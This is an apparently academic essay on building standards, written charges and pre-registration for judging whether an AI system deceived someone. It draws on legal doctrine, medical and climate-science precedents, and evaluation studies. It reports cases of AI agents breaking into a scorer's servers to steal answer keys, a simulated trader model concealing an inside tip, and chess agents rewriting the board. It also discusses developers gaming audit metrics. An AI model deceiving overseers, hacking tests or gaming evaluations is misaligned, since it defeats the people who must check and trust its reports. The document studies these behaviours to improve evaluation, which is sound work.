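In *Reconsidering the Relationship among Voluntary Acts, Strict Liability, and Negligence* (1990), Alexander acknowledges a "huge debt" to Kelman but rejects his conclusion that criminal law is radically indeterminate and full of internal contradictions. The deeper conflicts Kelman identifies, such as the one between free will and determinism, arise just as much in other areas of law and in moral theory. Alexander thinks a complete account of criminal law will eventually have to deal with these conflicts, but he uses Kelman's techniques to improve existing doctrines rather than discredit them.

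The two cases on attempts partly support both men. The same court read the same statute twice and chose opposite descriptions, as Kelman would expect. But Lord Bridge gave reasons for changing his mind. He had looked for a principle behind his distinction and found none, and the statute required the other answer. His change of mind would be hard to explain if argument played no part in choosing the description.

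The Stirone rule, at least, holds even if Kelman is right. It requires only that the prosecutor could not choose between sand and steel after seeing which worked better at trial, whether or not the grand jury had a good reason to charge interference with sand.

### No legislature and no agreed mind

A prosecutor works with elements that a legislature has written, usually for all cases and long before the current one. Nobody has done this for deception by AI systems, so whoever drafts a charge has to choose the elements while applying them to a particular system, often knowing who will benefit. The formal definition lists the basic elements (a signaller, a target, a false proposition, an intended decision) but doesn't supply the important wording.

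The other difference is that jurors take it for granted that a defendant had thoughts and infer only which ones, whereas a critic can dispute whether an AI system foresaw or believed anything at all. Having to infer intent does not in itself make an AI system a harder case than a silent defendant. Crump notes that, unless the accused confesses, the prosecution has to prove intent by inference from circumstances.

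Some legal devices can be used whatever is or isn't going on inside the system. For example, an auditor can stick to one charge, and an evaluator can ask precise questions. *Woollin* and *Shivpuri* are harder to transfer, because they depend on what the accused foresaw and believed. An investigator can use behaviour as a substitute, as the formal definition already does for belief. For foresight, the investigator could check whether the system acts differently when misleading the reader is no longer a likely result, or whether it can predict the reader's reaction when asked. The investigator should state in the charge which substitute they relied on, because another investigator might reasonably choose a different one.

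The description of an intended act can matter a great deal. Suppose several AI agents, while taking a test of their hacking ability, break into an outside company's servers, which hold both the answer keys and the program that scores the test. One investigator concludes that they broke in to steal the answers, and another that they broke in to learn how the scoring worked.

Both investigators are describing the same intrusion. Stealing answers sounds like cheating, and studying the scorer sounds more like reconnaissance, though the agents might have used either to raise their scores. In principle, the intention test could distinguish the two aims. If agents with a full explanation of the scorer did not attack the company, while agents with only the answer keys still did, it would be more accurate to say they wanted the scoring method. If a guaranteed top score stopped the attack in every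 case, "to get a higher score" would also be a true description.

The choice of description makes little difference to a charge of unauthorized access, since breaking in was the means under every description, but it could decide a charge of deception. The accuser would most naturally say that the agents deceived the people running the test into believing "the agents solved these tasks themselves". Submitting stolen answers would tend to create that belief. If the agents broke in to learn how a scorer works, the accuser would still have to identify a misleading submission, because that knowledge misleads nobody until an agent uses it to get credit for work it has not done. The agents may also have had different motives, so a careful accuser would name particular agents.

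### A written charge

The charge below applies these devices to the war game. For a real system, the signaller might be a coding assistant and the target its user. The proposition might be "the new code works", and the intended result might be that the user accepts the code.

Fixing the charge prevents several of the changes that reversed the verdict earlier. Nobody can substitute "S is defending" for the proposition, record T's daily report in place of its attack, use "always retreat" as the reference policy, or dismiss a retreat as too abnormal to consider. But a charge can't establish whether S observed its type, whether it merely carried out an operator's orders, or how much it liked defending. Those are questions of fact, and the parties will need evidence to answer them.

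| Item | Entry for the war game |
|---|---|
| Signaller | S. This charge does not accuse S's operator. |
| Target | T, who wanted to know whether it was safe to attack. |
| Occasion | Each battle in which S is weak, judged separately, from the moment S observes its type until T decides. |
| Conduct | S defended. S said nothing, so there are no words to quote. |
| Proposition | "S is strong." |
| T's false belief | T held off, as it would have done after observing a strong S. After observing a weak S, it would have attacked. |
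| S's own belief | S did not believe that it was strong. |
| Causation | If S had retreated, T would have attacked. Reviewers must consider this alternative however rarely S retreats. |
| Count 1: purposeful deception | S defended so that T would hold off. |
| Reference policy | Defend if strong, retreat if weak. |
| Test for count 1 | With T certain to hold off, a weak S would do strictly better by retreating (3 against 2). A tie is not enough. |
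| Count 2: knowing misleading | S observed that it was weak, and could foresee that T was virtually certain to believe the opposite, whether or not S wanted this. |
| Evidence of foresight | S's behaviour when T can see its type, compared with its behaviour when T cannot. |
| Not alleged | That S lied in words, or that it deceived T about whether it was defending. |
| Defences to both counts | S could not observe its type; S made no decision of its own; T would have held off anyway. |
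| Defence to count 1 only | With T certain to hold off, a weak S does at least as well by defending as by retreating. |
| Verdict | Yes or no on each count separately. |
| Changes | The accuser may drop a count. A new target, proposition or intended result requires a new charge. Both sides' models must address this one. |

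## Standard sets of variables and who should write them

Whoever drafts a written charge already knows whose system is accused and can choose the variables with that in mind. A standard set of variables would reduce that advantage by listing, before any dispute arises, what every causal model of an alleged deception must contain, much as a statute lists the elements of an offence.

In the war game, such a standard would stop a modeller from leaving S's type out of the graph. It would also set the range of values that a variable must allow, so a modeller could not represent T's conduct by a daily report that T always sends. And it would set the minimum evidence for each information link, because a modeller can otherwise add or delete the arrow from S's type to S's decision almost at will.

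The standard also needs a default reference policy. One candidate is the policy under which T decides as it would if it had observed the truth. In the war game, the only such policy is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. If S could not have followed it because it did not know its type, the deception charge fails for lack of an information link, and there is no need to substitute "always retreat" as the reference policy.

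A standard must leave open the payoffs, the proposition and what S actually observed. If it assumed that every weak signaller would rather retreat, for example, all habitual defenders would be judged deceptive in advance.

### Precedents in medicine and climate science

Trials of the same disease often measured different things, which made their results hard to combine, and researchers who measured many outcomes could report only the favorable ones. A *core outcome set* is a short list of outcomes that every trial for a condition should measure and report, though researchers may add others. In the early 1990s, an international group of rheumatologists called OMERACT agreed on a set for rheumatoid arthritis. It covers tender joints, swollen joints, pain, disability, overall assessments by patient and doctor, a blood marker of inflammation and, in trials lasting a year or more, X-rays.

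Researchers use these sets much more in some areas of health than in others. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds core outcome set uptake varies widely across different areas of health*, found that the share of trials measuring the full set ranged from none for gout to about four fifths for rheumatoid arthritis. Drug regulators recommended similar measures for rheumatoid arthritis, which probably increased use of the set.

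Climate scientists who study whether global warming made a heatwave or flood more likely have faced a problem closer to the one with deception verdicts. One team concluded that the 2010 Russian heatwave was mostly natural, and another that warming was probably responsible for the record heat. Otto and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed that the two findings were compatible. The first team had asked how much warming added to the temperature, and the second how much it raised the chance of such an event.

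*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure that the group World Weather Attribution developed over about two dozen studies. The steps are choosing which events to study, defining the event, analysing observations, testing climate models, combining their results, examining who was exposed, and communicating the answer. Investigators still define each event themselves, but they should choose a region and duration that match the damage. They must also check that a climate model reproduces the relevant weather before using its results.

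World Weather Attribution routinely follows the protocol in its rapid studies. Several other groups use different methods. The protocol therefore makes World Weather Attribution's verdicts comparable with each other, but someone who dislikes a verdict can still commission another kind of study.

A deception standard could set a compulsory minimum, as medicine does, and require a model to pass certain checks before anyone relies on it, as climate science does.

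### Four errors and the comparisons that would catch them

Shkolnikov names four errors that researchers make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from output that looks deceptive. He tested for them in two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Open weights let him read the probability a model gave to each possible answer before the software selected one.

Shkolnikov calls the first error *deferred commitment*, which means treating a system's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made one. In his version of the secret-number game, the models' later answers ranged across all ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. Other researchers had seen a model's answers drift during such games and inferred that its belief was changing. Shkolnikov reproduced the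 drift when there was no choice to remember, but it almost disappeared when there was one.

A standard could set the minimum evidence for an information link. The investigator would plant a fact, change it, and check whether the system's answers to a neutral question change too. The question has to be neutral because a signaller that always defends behaves the same whatever it sees, so its behaviour can't show whether it saw the fact.

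*Selection misattribution* means treating a false output as evidence that the model preferred it. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a twenty-line equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than a certain number of events. Under the usual sampling settings, Gemma could give the false answer in only 123 of 480 situations, and Qwen in only 31 of 480. In those situations, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of the false answers were sampled even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

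A standard should therefore have one variable for the system's preference and another for its output. Outsiders usually can't see all of a commercial model's probabilities, but they can estimate them by asking the same question many times under the same settings. Under this standard, one false answer would not be enough to show intention.

*Utility misattribution* is the error of assuming that a system prefers a falsehood because of what it gains by misleading someone. To test for such a motive, Shkolnikov used the simulated stock trader, which has received an inside tip and must answer its manager, Amy. In one condition Amy knows only what is in the report, and in the other she already knows about the tip, so hiding it cannot fool her. With money removed as a factor, keeping Amy uninformed raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen.

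The wording of the question had a large effect that those averages don't show. When the honest answer was "yes", the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the question so that the honest answer was "no", the differences fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. If a standard required this comparison but not both wordings, each side could choose the wording that gave the result it wanted.

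Telling Amy about the tip makes deception pointless because it can't succeed, whereas the formal intention test makes it pointless because the signaller will get what it wants anyway. The intention test is harder to run. Shkolnikov tried varying whether concealment would protect or forfeit the trader's gains, but the models did not reliably answer check questions about which report would cost money, so he declined to interpret the results as evidence about payoffs. The standard should require such checks, because we learn nothing from guaranteeing an outcome to a system that has not registered the guarantee.

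The last error, *emergence misattribution*, is to assume that a system devised a deceptive strategy when something else supplied it. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader an objective and a reason to conceal with one that also told it how to conceal. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned before answering, and he cut off the reasoning before it revealed the answer, the differences were about 36 and 29 points. He did not pre-register this experiment, and its results don't rule out that the models could have devised the tactic themselves.

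The corresponding variable is the source of the strategy. Investigators should record the full instructions and rerun the case without any sentence that supplies the tactic. The source matters mainly for deciding whether to name the system or its operator as the signaller, since a misled user is no better off if the falsehood was scripted.

Shkolnikov's experiments cover two mid-sized models and a few artificial scenarios, so they are better evidence about which comparisons to require than about how large an effect to expect.

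### Knowing the truth while conveying a falsehood

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), suggests another required variable. The paper compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, one of the ape researchers, studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly cued Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

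They argue that a deceiver must hold an accurate view of the facts while it misleads someone else. The formal definition requires only that S does not believe the false proposition, so a habitual defender that knows nothing about its own type can meet it. If the standard required evidence that S had the true information, the defender would not qualify.

Their criticism of a chess experiment shows why a variable's permitted range also matters. The experimenters reported how often AI agents "hacked" a game against a strong chess program. The agents sometimes rewrote the position on the board, but the definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. A variable with separate values for tampering and for unexpected moves would have distinguished the two.

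Summerfield and colleagues also suggest repeating a test with a mundane scenario in place of the sinister one. If a model wavers when given conflicting instructions about shutting down, researchers could check whether it also wavers when told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it does, the wavering may have little to do with self-preservation.

### Beliefs that change with the context

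Evidence of an accurate view is hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty needed to test a deception detector. Investigators often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another, but changing the prompt can change the belief.

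When researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model admit otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

In other cases, the model may be role-playing. One scenario in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that it was, but included novelistic descriptions of its own posture and expression. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, and they found that telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it break character in MASK scenarios.

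A biologist can use an animal's likely motives, such as hunger or fear, to infer its beliefs from its actions. We know much less about what, if anything, language models want, so the same behaviour can fit several combinations of belief and desire. Smith and colleagues think the correct interpretation may sometimes be underdetermined, in which case even honest experts with unlimited time could not agree on a label.

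This makes the neutral question proposed above less reliable, since the system may believe one thing when it answers that question and another when it talks to the user. Investigators can reduce this problem by changing as little of the original conversation as possible, rephrasing the question, and checking whether the system drops the claim when told to stop role-playing. They can also look at what the system does. If a coding assistant reports that all tests passed and then starts fixing one that failed, that action is better evidence of what it believed than either its report or its answer to the neutral question.

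A standard set of variables can stop people from hiding doubt about what an AI system S believed, even though it can't remove that doubt. The variable for S's view should have three values: true, false and undetermined. An investigator who can't establish what S believed would then have to record "undetermined" instead of choosing whichever value gives a verdict.

The table sketches what a first standard might contain.

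| Item | Fixed for all cases | Left to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The model must include whether it is true | Which proposition is at issue |
| T's decision | At least two values, which T would choose between according to what it observed | Which decision matters |
| S's information | Answers to a neutral question must follow the fact when investigators change it | What S observed |
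| S's view | True, false or undetermined | Which value the evidence supports |
| Preference and output | Separate variables; repeated runs at the original settings | How often S preferred the falsehood |
| T's prior knowledge | A comparison in which T already knows the truth, with questions worded both ways | The size of the difference |
| Guaranteed outcome | A comparison in which S gets the result anyway, with a check that S registered this | S's payoffs |
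| Source of the strategy | The full instructions, and a run without any supplied tactic | Who counts as the signaller |
| Reference policy | T decides as it would if it had observed the truth | What S would have had to do |

### Training systems to satisfy the list

Once developers know the required comparisons, they can train a system to do well on them without making it more honest elsewhere. Regulators of online platforms face the same difficulty. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask when a published safety score can still guarantee a limit on harm if the platform tries to exploit the score.

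In their model, a classifier scores each item that a platform recommends, and the average score must stay below a limit. The platform can change the caption or wording of harmful content, and some versions score much lower. Their small example catalogue has four harmless items and three harmful ones, with each harmful item in an original and a disguised version. The originals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and the disguised versions between 0.10 and 0.15. With a limit of 0.20, a platform maximizing engagement could recommend only harmful content and still pass.

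The repair is to group equivalent versions beforehand and give every version the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by disguising an item. In the same catalogue, the harmful share fell from 100% to 7.4% with this repair, and to 14.6% when each version got its group's average score instead. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the mean harmful share was 100% when the auditor scored each version separately and 11.6% with the repair.

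The repaired score also gives a guarantee. Let *M* be the platform's average score and α the lowest value among the top scores of the harmful groups. Let η be the largest share of recommendations that could go to items with the wrong label. Then

$$\text{true harmful share} \;\le\; \frac{M}{\alpha} + \eta.$$

With *M* = 0.20, α = 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful, whatever strategy the platform chooses. The guarantee depends on three conditions. The auditor must publish the groups before the platform responds. The classifier must recognize at least one version of every harmful item, because a very small α makes the bound useless. The error limit must hold for each version separately, since a platform could direct all its traffic to the few items the auditor mislabelled. The proof covers only versions already in the published groups, and all the scores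 in the tests were artificial.

For deception tests, the equivalent would be to group different wordings of a question and report the worst result. This would stop a developer from testing Gemma only with negatively worded questions and reporting 8 points instead of 59. But it would also help a hostile auditor, because the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. The rule is better suited to deciding which systems need further testing than to finding that a system deceived somebody.

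The second study, *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), simulates a firm that reports a measure twelve times, once every six months. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags any that differ from the truth by more than sampling error could explain. One strategy, "Drift", adds 0.05 to every report to represent a firm that settles on one convenient reading of an ambiguous measure. Another, "Cherry-pick", represents a firm that tries five definitions each time and reports the most flattering result.

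An auditor checking every third report caught Drift at the first check. Cherry-pick took slightly longer to catch, because its error varied from report to report. A third strategy, "Attrition", added the same 0.05 but cut the sample from 1,000 cases to 100. This widened the margin for sampling error from about 0.03 to 0.10, so the auditor never flagged the report, however many rounds it checked. When the auditor required at least 500 cases, it caught Attrition at the first check. A firm that knew which reports the auditor would check could be honest in those and exaggerate in the others. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them secret, in every simulated run it caught both of the simpler strategies that remained available.

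These simulations use strategies that the researchers wrote in advance, so they don't show how often real firms behave this way. The auditor also knows the true value exactly, which makes Drift easy to catch. With deception there may be no agreed value to compare with, so a convenient reading could go unnoticed indefinitely unless the standard already specified which reading to use.

The results still suggest how to make a deception standard harder to train against. Whoever writes the standard should publish the variables and required comparisons but keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly. They should also set a minimum number of runs, so that nobody can hide an effect by testing too little. A system could still learn to behave honestly only in situations that resemble tests, and keeping the scenarios secret would not expose this if the new ones looked as artificial as the old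 ones.

### Who should write the standard

Developers know their systems best and can afford to send staff to years of meetings, so they could easily dominate a drafting body. They could then tilt the standard in their favor with modest proposals, such as leaving out one variable or requiring evidence that only they can collect, like a model's internal probabilities.

Burnat and Davidson's study of platform scores includes a sketch of lobbying that shows how technical such influence might be. They consider a platform that argues for a looser test of which items count as equivalent. The platform gains nothing by adding items that really are equivalent, and adding items that aren't creates labelling errors, which the auditor must allow for in η. But their formulas imply that a platform could also gain by arguing for a *stricter* test. In one of their examples, raising the threshold separates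 a harmful item from its disguised version, which then keeps its own low score. This lowers α from 0.85 to 0.10, and at a limit of 0.20 the guarantee becomes worthless.

Developers should have a minority of seats on the body, because they know what is technically possible. They should sit alongside evaluators, statisticians, lawyers and people who rely on AI systems, and the funding should come from a source that no developer controls. Minutes should record who proposed each variable and who opposed it.

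The history of the arthritis set supports including users. The doctors and researchers who drew it up had not included fatigue. Patients joined OMERACT's discussions in 2002 and said how much fatigue mattered to them, and the group later recommended measuring it too. People misled by a chatbot might similarly point out a decision engineers had not thought to record, such as whether a user stopped looking for a second opinion.

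Rivals and campaigners can also capture a committee and, for instance, lower the evidence required for an information link. Treating the list as a minimum limits the damage from omissions, because either side can add a missing variable and explain why. This does not help when a requirement on the list is bad, so the body also needs a way to suspend an item before the next full revision.

### Systems that the standard did not foresee

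A list of variables that suits a chatbot may suit other systems badly. A group of agents may have no single member that both knows the truth and sends the message. Future models may reason without producing any readable text, in which case a standard could not use written reasoning as evidence of belief. Smith and colleagues warn that even a test that works for one current model may not work for another. In an early version of one dataset, a user asked about modifying a virus, said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. The dataset's designers would have counted a wrong letter as deception, but Gemma 3 27B often gave one and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan.

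Variables stay usable for longer if they are defined by their role in the causal model. "What the signaller had observed" can apply to a chatbot, a group of agents or a system that does not use language, but "what the model wrote in its reasoning" applies only to systems that write out their reasoning. The methods for measuring each variable will go out of date faster, so they belong in a separate document that the body can revise more often. Researchers who develop core outcome sets make the same separation, usually agreeing on what to measure before they choose how to measure it.

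Investigators will sometimes need to depart from the list. When they do, they should publish the reason and, where possible, the verdicts under both the standard model and their own. If the verdicts agree, the departure did no harm. If they disagree, readers can see which change produced the difference, and the drafting body has a case to consider at its next revision. Unless the rules require investigators to commit to a model in each case before testing begins, they could wait to see both verdicts before deciding that the system was unusual.

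## Committing to the model before the results are known

Even with a standard set of variables, investigators must still choose the proposition, the test situations and the evidence for the system's goals. If they make those choices after seeing the results, they can keep whichever model gives the verdict they prefer. Pre-registration means recording the model and the decision rule with a third party before the results are known. Of the disclosure requirements that Chou and colleagues compared, only pre-registration would expose selection among plausible models, but none of the rules they surveyed requires it.

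### The registration record

Whoever will build the causal model should write the record after the charge is fixed and before seeing how the system behaves in the planned tests. They should then send it to a custodian whom neither side controls, such as a regulator or a public registry, and the custodian should date it. Most of the record can be published immediately, but the test scenarios should stay sealed until the tests are over.

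Researchers have already worked out much of what such a record needs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt a common registration form to experiments with language models. Their version requires the exact prompts, the sampling settings, the formula that turns answers into a result, and a rule for answers that fit no permitted category. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), which covers data analysis by AI tools, requires analysts to state beforehand what would make them distrust their own result and to disclose any stake in it, so that readers know how much scrutiny it needs.

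Suppose an auditor has filed the written charge against S in the war game. The record might look like this, though the thresholds are only illustrations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charge | Both counts, as filed |
| Interests | A rival of S's developer is paying the auditor |
| Already known | S has defended in every game so far; the auditor has run no other tests on it |
| Variables and ranges | S's type (strong, weak); S's action (defend, retreat); T's action (attack, hold off); a payoff for each player |
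| Information links | S observes its type; T observes only S's action |
| Evidence that S observes its type | When asked, S gives its type correctly in at least 190 of 200 games |
| Reference policy | Defend if strong, retreat if weak |
| Evidence for S's payoffs | The model does not assume which action a weak S prefers; S's choices in situation C decide this |
| Test situations | 200 games each, with S weak. A: the ordinary game. B: T can see S's type. C: T must hold off whatever S does, and the auditor tells S so. D: the ordinary game, with an irrelevant message as long as the one in C |
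| T's false belief | T holds off in A and attacks in B |
| Count 1, purposeful deception | Yes if S defends in at least 150 games in both A and D, and retreats in at least 150 in C; otherwise no |
| Count 2, knowing misleading | Yes if S defends in at least 150 games in A and retreats in at least 150 in B; otherwise no |
| Failed tests | If S misstates the guarantee in more than 20 games in C, the auditor rewords it and repeats C once; after a second failure, the auditor drops count 1 |
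| Reporting | Every game, including failed ones |

Situation D guards against the problem in the GPT-4 explosives recipe example, where an added sentence changed more than the evaluator intended. If S also retreats after an irrelevant message, its retreat in C is no evidence about what it wanted from T.

Drafting a record can also expose a fault in the charge. The charge's test for foresight compares S's behaviour when T can see S's type with its behaviour when T cannot. But a weak S with a taste for defending would defend in both cases, even if it knew that T would be misled in one of them. The auditor would then have to answer "no" on count 2, although that count was meant to catch this kind of signaller.

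The auditor can repair this by filing an amendment before any games take place, leaving the original entry visible and explaining the problem. Under the new rule, the auditor would ask S, in separate runs, what T will conclude from seeing S defend. If the auditor noticed the fault only after watching S defend in situation B, an amendment would still be legitimate, but the auditor would have to state in it which results they had seen, and give the verdict under both rules in the report. Readers could then judge whether the auditor had corrected a mistake or changed the rule to preserve a finding of deception.

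With the record in place, the altered versions of the war game fare as follows.

| Altered version | Treatment under the record |
|---|---|
| The proposition, T's decision, the reference policy or the ranking of retreats differs from the charge | Excluded, as under the charge alone |
| S does not observe its type | Accepted only if S fails the question about its type |
| S has a flat taste for defending | Accepted only if S goes on defending in C |
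| S has the flat taste, but the auditor omits it | No effect on count 1, because S's choices replace the assumed payoffs |
| The operator decides, with two orders or three | Still available as a defence for S; accusing the operator requires a new charge |

Adding the record to the charge makes it possible to settle disputes about S's observations and preferences with evidence that both sides knew about in advance. The record helps less with questions about the operator, because an S that mechanically follows a standing order to defend would behave in all four situations just like an S that enjoys defending. Both get a "no" on count 1, but for different reasons, and a reader who wants to know whom to blame will need the operator's instructions.

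### Evidence from medicine and economics

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements in heart research, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

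Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance, they might have presented that benefit as their main result, and the success rate after 2000 could have looked much like the rate before it.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to registration, because the registered trials were also the recent ones. Kaplan and Irvin rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, since in both periods about three fifths of trials used a placebo. But newer heart drugs may have offered smaller gains. Trials also counted as registered if they were registered before publication, even if they had already begun, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000.

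The kind of outcome changed too. By a rough sorting of the listed trials, 16 of the 30 early ones had an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their main outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Researchers had therefore changed what they meant by a treatment that works, which is separate from whether they reported all their results. This change doesn't account for the fall in successes, because among trials that counted deaths or illness, successes still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

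In a trial called SANDS, one of the two later successes, the declared outcome was the thickness of an artery wall. The treatment helped on that measure, so the researchers could report a benefit without switching outcomes. But the treated patients did not have fewer deaths or cardiovascular events, and they had significantly more adverse events.

Registration also works only if someone compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require researchers to report the outcomes they had specified and to declare any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 undeclared new outcomes.

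Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. A registry for deception verdicts would therefore need paid staff to do the comparing and the power to publish their findings.

The project did not treat a change as misreporting if the authors declared it, since there are often good reasons to change an outcome. Goldacre and colleagues themselves added two outcomes at the end of their study, said so, and explained why. They did not try to judge whether other people's reasons were good.

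Registering a study without a detailed analysis plan may achieve very little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals. They found that many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to restrict the analysis. According to an earlier version of the paper, the results of registered studies did not differ meaningfully from those of unregistered ones. Studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Economists who write complete plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. A deception record containing only "we will test whether S deceives T" would also lack a detailed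 analysis plan.

These studies concern selective reporting. They are good evidence that a detailed record, with someone to enforce it, would stop an auditor from running twenty test situations and reporting only three, but they don't provide comparable evidence that registration improves the choice of concepts. A developer who sincerely declares "S is defending" as the proposition and reports faithfully on it is in the same position as the SANDS researchers.

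### When an interested party's plan helps its reader

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, explain when it makes sense to let a party with a stake write the plan. They model an analyst who sees some results and chooses which to report, and a decision-maker who acts on the report. The analyst can't falsify results but can hide them, because the decision-maker doesn't know which experiments succeeded. One of their examples is a drug company reporting to a regulator.

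If the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, a plan is unnecessary, since the analyst has no reason to hide anything. A plan becomes useful when their interests conflict and the analyst knows something the decision-maker does not, such as which experiments are feasible. Without a plan, the decision-maker can't make use of that knowledge, because an analyst who speaks after seeing the results will say whatever serves their own interests.

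Suppose an analyst might run up to ten experiments, any of which might not be completed, on a treatment that has no effect. A reader who takes the reported results at face value, using a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time, will find an effect nearly half the time. Insisting on seeing all ten results avoids this error, but the reader will then almost never detect a real effect, because all ten experiments are rarely completed.

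In the best solution, the analyst picks any test that keeps false positives within the agreed limit before the results are known. The reader later applies that test and assumes the worst about every result that the analyst planned to use but did not report. The analyst then gains nothing by hiding results and has a reason to plan only what is likely to succeed.

In a deception case, the worst result a reader could assume for an unreported test depends on who registered the plan. If the auditor in the war game registers situations A to D but reports only A, B and C, a reader should assume that S also retreated in D, which defeats count 1. If a developer registers the same four but doesn't report C, the reader should assume that S retreated in C. The rule should not apply to tests that a neutral custodian confirms were impossible to run.

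A simple plan can be enough. In an example based on an experiment about incentives for dull work, Kasy and Spiess compare the best possible plan with the best simple one. When the analyst knew which experiments would go ahead, the chance of detecting an effect was about 52% with the best plan and 50% with the simple one. When the experiments might fall through, the chances were 32% and 26%. It is therefore worth planning in detail for tests that fall through mainly when that is likely to happen.

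The theory also shows a limit of registration. The decision-maker has to restrict the analyst to acceptable plans, and "acceptable" has a clear meaning in the theory because both sides agree on the hypothesis and can calculate how often a test would wrongly reject it. In a dispute over deception, the parties may disagree about the hypothesis itself. A developer can file a complete record with "always retreat" as the reference policy, follow that record exactly and announce a pre-registered finding of no deception. Registration would make the verdict look more trustworthy without improving the model. A custodian should therefore refuse a record that does not address the charge or that departs from the standard variables without explanation.

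### Private trials before registration

Registration protects readers best when the data do not exist yet. A medical researcher can't know how next year's patients will respond, but an AI developer can quickly try a test on its own system before registering it. Suppose each wording of a test has a one-in-ten chance of clearing a deceptive system by luck. A developer that privately tries ten independent wordings has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that clears the system, and can then register that wording as though it were the only one tried.

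Thomas and colleagues propose a way to avoid this for researchers who use language models as measuring instruments. The researcher registers the whole experiment, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model released. Nobody outside the company that makes the model could have tuned the experiment to it.

They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was what share of a set of peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was zero. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which is about half the time. They put both questions to 20 models using 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as a successful "hack" if its answer was at least 3 percentage points too high.

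On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the reviews task and 32 of 44 failed in the calorie task. Even when the researcher chose the most promising combination, at least 60% failed. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out, and then ran it on that model. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed.

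The calorie figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each result rested on only 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would put the second day lower in at least 53 of those pairs about 31% of the time. Such a fluke would fail to recur on the next model in about 69% of cases, close to the 73% observed, so repeating the test on fresh data might have worked as well as testing another model. The reviews task gives clearer signs of quirks in particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed between 11% and 13% of the human reviews to AI when it received them in batches, while the next models to give valid answers attributed none.

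The proposal suits an outside evaluator who tests each new release. Such an evaluator would have waited about two weeks, on average, for the next model in the study. The proposal doesn't suit a charge against a system already in use, because the next model is a different system and its behaviour is weak evidence about the accused one. It also fails when the registrant is the developer, who can test a model for months before anyone else sees it.

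Even when the system already exists, the test situations can be new. The record would describe how to generate them, and the custodian would have someone else write them after the deposit. A wording that worked by luck in private trials would then probably stop working, but a consistently biased wording would still bias the results, so the standard's rule about wording questions both ways still matters. Registrants should declare every earlier trial they have run on the system, with penalties for leaving any out.

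### Registration in AI evaluation today

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that publication venues in AI research do not require pre-registration. Nobody appears to have counted how many evaluations of AI systems researchers register voluntarily. Several recent proposals would make pre-registration more common.

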